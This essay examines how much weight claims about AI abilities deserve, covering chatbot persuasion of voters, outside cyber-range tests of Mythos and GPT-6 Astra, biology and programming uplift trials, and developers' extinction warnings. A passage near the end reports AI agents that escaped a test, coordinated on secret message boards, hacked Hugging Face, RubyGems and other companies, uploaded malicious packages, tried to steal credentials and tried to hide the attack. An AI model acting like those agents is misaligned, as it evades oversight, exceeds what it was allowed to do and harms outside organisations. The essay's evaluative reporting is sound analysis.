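There is some evidence about how many voters a chatbot might reach. Some Americans asked ChatGPT for help deciding how to vote in the 2026 midterms, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported. But an analysis by Anthropic, which Velez and colleagues cite, found that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation.

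If a typical user has 50 conversations before an election (an assumed number) and the subject comes up equally often for everyone, about 23 percent of users will have at least one conversation about it. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, so this would be about 11 percent of adults. But the conversations are probably concentrated among people interested in politics, and an ordinary chatbot isn't designed to persuade them. Even 5 percent is therefore probably too high for a chatbot that waits for users to bring up politics.

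The effect measured in experiments should also be smaller for a presidential race. If a conversation moved opposing voters by 4 points instead of 21, the gain in the main example would be 0.08 points. The other side could also use a chatbot and cancel out some of that gain. Repeated conversations might make the effect larger or longer-lasting, but researchers haven't established whether they do.

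Campaigns may reach more people by starting the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A text can reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics, but those people would have to keep replying for several minutes to have a conversation like those in the experiments.

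## Outside tests of what AI developers say their models can do

Researchers could test Sam Altman's prediction about persuasion because anyone can talk to OpenAI's chatbots, but in April 2026 Anthropic made a claim about a model that few outsiders could use. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, described Claude Mythos Preview as "a leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

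Attackers could use the same abilities, so Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and planned to develop better safeguards before releasing similar models. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They got up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws before attackers found them.

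Outsiders could check some of this immediately, because the maintainers of OpenBSD and two other showcase projects had already fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April. The hash stops Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but it doesn't show how serious a flaw is or whether an older model would have found it too.

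In the New York Times, Thomas Friedman made a stronger claim than Anthropic had. He warned that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist would be able to hack any major infrastructure system.

### Sceptics and a rival seller

Schneier, in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. But he accepted that the new models were better at attacking software, and he thought the people panicking were right about the problem, though not necessarily about the timing.

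The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, was more dismissive. He noted that GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of the known flaws researchers gave it in a 2024 study, and that Anthropic had already reported that its previous model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 unknown ones. He also cited a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, on which Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent. Newport considered this solid but incremental progress. He advised readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent had checked them.

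The gain of 16.5 points looks less modest when measured by failures, which fell by half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent of the tasks. (With a later, revised score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6, they fell by about a third.) The benchmark, CyberGym, also left little room for higher scores, which can make a large difference in ability look small. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), estimated that about 5 percent of CyberGym's tasks were too vaguely described to solve, and treated the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models were already near the maximum score.

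Newport's other main evidence was an experiment by the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported that the company had tested small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, and one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Newport also cited the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, who, as a reader pointed out beneath the essay, was only quoting AISLE's experiment.

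AISLE's models had a much easier task than Mythos because they received the flawed piece of code and often a hint, whereas Mythos started with entire programs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle beside a single straw instead of in a haystack. Fort acknowledged the difference and called the results an upper limit on what the small models could find by themselves.

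The small models also raised many false alarms. After a reader reported that one of them still flagged the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. In a program with 10,000 functions, 10 of them seriously flawed, a model that caught all 10 but also flagged two-thirds of the sound functions would produce 6,660 false reports. Ordinary sound code is probably easier to recognise as sound than newly repaired code, but a model that flagged only 1 percent of sound functions would still produce about ten false reports for every correct one.

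AISLE also had a product to sell, a competing system for finding flaws that can use any developer's models. Fort concluded that the lasting advantage in this business lies in the system, not the model. That conclusion helps AISLE commercially, as talk of a leap helps Anthropic. Newport had relied on AISLE's claim even though he wanted readers to discount claims from AI companies.

AISLE's record in real software is better evidence than its experiment. Fort counted more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects. In June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of the 18 flaws recently disclosed in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. This record shows that a company without Mythos can find serious flaws, but it doesn't show that a small model can do so without an elaborate system around it.

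### One claim about two abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers had also worked on the largest chatbot study, was able to test Mythos itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level exercises that involved attacking a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025.

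AISI also tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", had 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

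The simulated company was also an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The result supported Anthropic's claim of progress but was far from enough to support Friedman's warning.

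*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version a month later. The newer version took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed, in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, so anyone who judged the product by tests of the earlier one would have underestimated it.

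Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and separated the two abilities in Anthropic's claim. To measure how well models exploit flaws, it combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. At the previous pace of progress, a model this good would have appeared around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5, so Mythos's lead over its rival is less certain than its lead over the trend. Some of the scores came from Anthropic or from companies it had given access to, but AISI's results were among those that contributed most to the jump.

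Evidence about finding flaws was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 organisations, including users of Mythos. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it, or about 3.6 times that level, in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and an organisation that searches 3.6 times as hard with an older model might also find 3.6 times as many flaws.

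Separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending would require giving an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. The curl project came closest to a natural check, because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Epoch AI suggested that those tools had already found whatever Mythos could have found. But AISLE later found more flaws in curl, so unless those were in newly written code, some flaws were still undiscovered after the Mythos test.

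Curl is only one heavily examined project, and other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos on a par with elite security researchers, though Mythos had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save people a lot of checking.

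Much of the dispute disappears once recognising flaws is separated from exploiting them. AISLE's evidence was about recognising flaws, where earlier models were already good and Mythos's advantage was unclear. Anthropic's best evidence was about exploiting them, and Fort had conceded that Mythos seemed to be ahead there. Schneier had made the same distinction within a week of the announcement. He thought it favoured defenders for now, because they only have to find a flaw to fix it, while attackers also have to exploit it. Newport was right to ask for independent tests, but those tests contradicted his suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for benchmarks.

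In June, while the argument continued, the Trump administration shut down access to a successor, Mythos 5, before allowing Anthropic to offer it to a limited group of approved organisations, Axios reported. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier's website, objected to leaving such decisions to a company. That objection starts from Anthropic's claim that its model could find thousands of exploitable flaws, but other people had tested much of that claim by then.

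### A harder network

By December, AISI had built a range without the obvious weaknesses of The Last Ones. Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security, and AISI didn't plant a way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

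| Reported | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
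| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run lasted 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, and the cost fell from $429 to $168. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74 percent, still far above the zero that OpenAI's older model managed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

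The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, and it notes in its post and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results don't apply to the public versions with safeguards on. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

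Switching off safeguards makes sense when the aim is to measure what a model can do, because someone who stole the model might remove them. But a test without safeguards is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can do. The setup error is a bigger problem, because nobody can know how much it helped without repeating the test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, though, it was not enough to make the range easy.

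OpenAI had rated both models' cyber abilities as "Critical", a rating it gives to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. But the outside security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, despite consistent success against others.

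The two results may be compatible, because "hardened" can describe only how a network is built or can also cover the people and software watching it. Irregular's scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Its scores for evasion, which normally means avoiding detection, barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent, and a model didn't need evasion on Zero Energy. A range with active defenders might therefore show a smaller jump, but this is a guess until somebody builds one and publishes the results.

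### A discovery that outsiders can't examine

Four days after AISI published its results, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

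Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. The AES result is harder to check. Software can verify a formal proof, but experts may still have to confirm that it proves the relevant theorem.

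Nobody outside a small circle can do either for the December findings, but there is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. On 3 December, two days before the joint statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists about a discovery that affected algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse did not say who had made it, but he was confirming a warning from the US National Security Agency, which had credited AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the agency had been referring to their findings.

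Whitehouse had learned of the discovery through classified channels and didn't say how anyone had checked it. Still, two rival companies had each found weaknesses, and an agency that sells no AI had called the discovery valid. A sceptic who dismissed the statement as advertising would have to explain why the British and American governments supported it.

The governments confirmed weaknesses in cryptography, which is not quite the same as confirming what AI can do. Researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could mean that a model did nearly all the work or that it helped an expert with a few steps. Anthropic's published results from July make a large contribution plausible. The difference hardly matters to someone who runs a bank's computers, because the weaknesses need fixing either way. But someone trying to estimate how capable the models are would need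 to know how much they contributed, and the companies are withholding that information.

### Open models and biological weapons

None of these tests measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group who do the task with the tools they would otherwise have used. A 2023 dispute about biological weapons showed what happens when researchers leave out that group.

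Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) about the risks of releasing powerful models for anyone to download, including that they might help bioterrorists. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the paper's biology citations and concluded that none was good evidence for the bioterrorism risk. Several traced back to one classroom exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and received alarming answers. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine, so nobody could tell how much of the information the students would have found without chatbots.

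1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements about its own tests the best evidence, but outsiders couldn't see the data. Anthropic sells access to models that people can't download, so those who cited it against open models were repeating a competitor's claim. Another paper that autumn, by Anjali Gopal and colleagues, reported that people had obtained dangerous information from an open model whose safeguards had been removed by further training. It too lacked a comparison group that used only the internet.

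Missing comparisons don't show that the models were harmless, and some of the authors were mainly worried about future models. Researchers soon ran better tests. In a RAND study, Christopher Mouton and colleagues (2024) had experts judge how workable teams' attack plans were, and found no significant difference between teams with a language model and teams without one. OpenAI (2024) gave GPT-4 to half of 100 biology experts and students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those with only the internet, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

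These studies tested written answers, but a person with good instructions may still fail in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, tested laboratory work. Over the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

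So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, and a gain of 6 points would have almost doubled the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

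The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, which some people had feared because the models scored so well on biology benchmarks. It is weak evidence against a modest benefit, and it didn't test late-2026 models. Another trial would be needed to find out whether better models help more. They might explain a failed experiment more accurately or notice a mistake in a photograph, but the success rate might barely change if novices mainly lack hands-on practice.

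### Programmers who thought they were faster

In a similar trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks for which the programmers could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. The researchers later found that they could no longer repeat the trial properly.

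This is a good reason not to treat customers' praise as an independent test. The programmers had nothing to sell and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped or slowed them down. Reports from Anthropic's partners about Mythos are more reliable when they give counts, such as the number of confirmed flaws, than when they describe how much effort the model saved.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). But 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger than its estimates and decided to redesign the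 study.

An invented example shows how holding back tasks distorts the result. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If programmers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the trial will measure a saving of about 17 percent. As a tool improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of trial can become less accurate.

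### What the tests leave out

A benchmark usually gives the model a well-defined, preselected task. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's index even include a description of the security flaw, while a real attacker has to choose a target and find a flaw before exploiting it. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, so they are the best source for tracking a trend, but they stop showing it when models approach the maximum score.

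Cyber ranges require a model to connect many steps, but their designers choose the obstacles. On the Zero Energy range, a noisy attack carried no penalty because no one was there to notice it. Success there shows that a model can get through this kind of network under these conditions, but not how likely a criminal with the public version is to get into a particular company.

Trials account for people's mistakes and limited patience, but the participants may not resemble the people of most concern. Volunteers who spend a summer learning laboratory work may be unlike a determined group with money and some training. Serious harm could also come from one person in 10,000, and a trial with 153 participants can't show how much AI would help someone that unusual. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the models they tested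 were at least six months old.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's abilities in cybersecurity were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too. AI's abilities in biology may improve at a different pace, since a model can't practise laboratory work as easily as hacking.

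A finding of no effect may not apply to the models people are using when they read it, even if it was correct about every model studied. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's latest model in late June, and its Sol version failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If AISI had published that failure in July as evidence that OpenAI's models couldn't break into a hardened network, the conclusion would have been out of date by mid-November. Positive results usually last longer. Mythos's success against a weakly defended network in April still shows that AI can break into one, and later models have done more.

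## How much weight developers' own warnings deserve

Outside tests can check what a model does now, but not a warning about what AI will do by the end of the decade. Jacob Coxon gave such a warning on 8 September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it "could kill us all" by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt."

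*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that the thread had 169 million views within five days. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

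Politicians of both parties responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues that America must beat China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development because "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Sanders takes this claim from the developers, so unless he has other evidence, his case is only as reliable as their word.

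Coxon had said little that was new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's timing was better, because the public had turned against data centers that spring. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the 169 million views are not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

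### Sincere warnings that also sell

*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) recounts that Richard Seymour first reacted on X by calling AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game". His essay in Jacobin is much better, because its argument works even if nobody is lying. People often ask why anyone would build something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Seymour answers that "the risk is the justification". The reasoning is that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, conscientious people should get there first, and they need an enormous amount of money to do so.

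This reasoning goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the case for creating it as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Amodei and others then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which presented itself as the more careful company. Each group of worried people added another competitor. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares in October 2026, it described the sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

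Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks AI can be dangerous and warnings about it can still work as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end history. A machine that can wipe out civilization, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails". He writes that warnings like Coxon's help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

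Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, so his argument can't be used to show that they aren't. If true and false warnings both sell, the fact that a warning sells doesn't help anyone tell whether it is true.

The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best. Developers do know best about some things, such as how quickly models are improving. But a pretraining researcher has no special knowledge of how hard it is to release a virus or how governments would respond to an attack.

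### Do warnings attract buyers?

If warnings work as advertising, they should persuade somebody to buy, most likely investors. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, claims that stories about rogue AI "impress potential investors". Anthropic's share sale seems to support this. Its filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares on 19 November. The price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

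A company selling shares has to disclose risks by law. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to them, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. The difference could mean that Anthropic wanted to sound dangerous, or only that it had careful lawyers. The sale shows that the warning didn't scare investors away, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the warning attracted any.

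Ordinary customers are a less promising audience for such warnings. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a salesman for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks perfectly but may kill its owner. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and his examples of what they offer are help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. In paid advertising to the public, companies seem to promote AI's convenience rather than warn of extinction.

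The companies also have reason to fear the political consequences. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described them as "in full panic" about public hostility and said both parties might rush to slow AI down. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Coxon as claiming that executives tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, they are understating their fears rather than exaggerating them to sell AI. But this is one person's account of private conversations, and executives may speak differently to investors.

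### Attention to present harms

Even a warning that doesn't help a company sell anything could be useful to it if it distracted people from harm the company is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender says the companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Marx considers the environmental threat greater than the threat from rogue AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds military uses of AI to these harms.

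*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. So individuals don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry. Institutions may be different, since a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less to spend on working conditions. The review treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

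*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. ChatGPT could have produced both by exciting investors and frightening other people. Politics in 2026 doesn't fit a simple story of distraction either. Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. The technology critic Brian Merchant rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but writes in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that the idea may strengthen the movement against big technology companies.

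Bender and Marx could be right about where Congress spends its time, but that would justify changing the agenda without showing that the warning is false. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks.

### People with less to sell

Replies to Seymour came from the left as well. Leigh Phillips points out that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" isn't that there are no wolves. Many of those who want stronger precautions are academics, regulators or whistleblowers with no AI to sell. Phillips names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the UK AI Security Institute. But they support a narrower claim than Coxon's. Bailey has warned about risks to the banking system, which someone can take seriously without expecting deaths.

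Others gave up jobs in the industry. Hinton left Google, and in the days after Coxon's resignation two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced that they were moving to the evaluator METR. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) counts them among the people echoing Coxon. Leaving a well-paid job is some evidence of sincerity, although a former employee may keep shares in the company and can gain an audience by leaving. It's weaker evidence that the warnings are right, since people who have worked together for years tend to read and worry about the same things.

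The companies' disclosures about their own products are harder to explain as advertising. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers brought in by OpenAI described about 1,200 agents that used secret message boards to plan the attack and then tried to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their testing.

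A company that publishes such a report invites lawsuits, regulation and awkward questions from customers. It may also expect the victims to talk anyway and prefer to disclose the incident first. OpenAI didn't always do so. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed an attack on RubyGems, a repository of widely used code, only after outsiders had reported it. Those outsiders said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign", though it would have had little reason to play them down if rogue agents were good for business.

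### How a motive changes the evidence

To decide how much weight a statement deserves, it helps to compare how likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true with how likely they would be to make it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

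Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) that a developer's new model can do some dangerous task. The table shows how likely they should think this is after different people say the model can do it. All the numbers are invented.

| Who makes the statement | Chance of making it if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
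| An expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| A developer that gains from the claim | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A developer that loses by admitting it | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |

The developer with something to gain would probably make the claim either way, so the statement raises the probability that the claim is true only from 20 to 27 percent. It would lower that probability only if the developer were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. A critic who hears a sales pitch and concludes that the product doesn't work is assuming this, usually without noticing.

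An independent test changes the estimate much more. If a test has a 90 percent chance of confirming a real ability and a 10 percent chance of confirming an imaginary one, a positive result raises the probability that the ability is real from 27 percent to 77 percent. This is roughly what happened when outsiders confirmed much of Anthropic's claim about Mythos and hacking.

In the third row, the developer seldom admits the ability even if it exists, so silence would lower the probability that it exists only from 20 percent to 15.

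Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. If ten employees each made the statement in the second row independently, the factor of 1.5 would apply ten times and raise the probability to about 94 percent. But Hubinger, Marks and Coxon worked for the same company and had seen much of the same evidence, so after the first of them spoke, the others added far less. The same applies to ten sceptics who all cite one essay.

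Seymour's concession of good faith is consistent with the table, because the 60 percent doesn't have to represent lying. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI, and the company has probably attracted people who already shared the worry, so we would expect many sincere believers there even if the worry were mistaken. Marks's remark about senior employees is ambiguous for the same reason. Senior staff may see more of the unreleased models, but they may also have been the most worried to begin with, and they probably own more shares.

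Coxon's posts contain one claim about what his colleagues believe and another about whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. The first deserves more weight, because he heard his colleagues state their beliefs and several of them confirmed them in public. The second is a prediction about something no one has observed.

### Warnings that came to little

Because we can only guess at developers' motives, it helps to check their past warnings against what happened. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no flood of machine-written propaganda followed. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-2,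 and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who helped explain the decision to withhold it, later co-founded Anthropic.

The GPT-2 episode counts against OpenAI's judgement, but less than people often suggest. OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. A precaution may also be sensible even when the harm is unlikely. If a company delays a model because of a 5 percent chance of serious misuse, the misuse won't happen 19 times out of 20, but the delay may still be the right choice. The warning was exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, but it was an early description of where such models were heading, since anyone can now produce fluent fake text cheaply.

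Predictions about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were less accurate. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AI-generated disinformation was among his greatest concerns with an election coming. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, after surveying about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Some fakes appeared, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, so that figure deserves some discounting too.

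The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half had no deceptive intent, and they argued that most of the rest could have been made cheaply without AI. This result suited them too, because they had published a book that year arguing that many claims about AI are exaggerated.

The people who predicted a wave of deepfakes were right that software could clone a politician's voice, but they overestimated how many people would use it that way and how much difference it would make, since someone who wants to believe a rumour doesn't need a convincing recording. Altman's testimony also warned of persuasion in one-on-one conversations, and that warning has held up better, since later experiments found that chatbots can change people's opinions.

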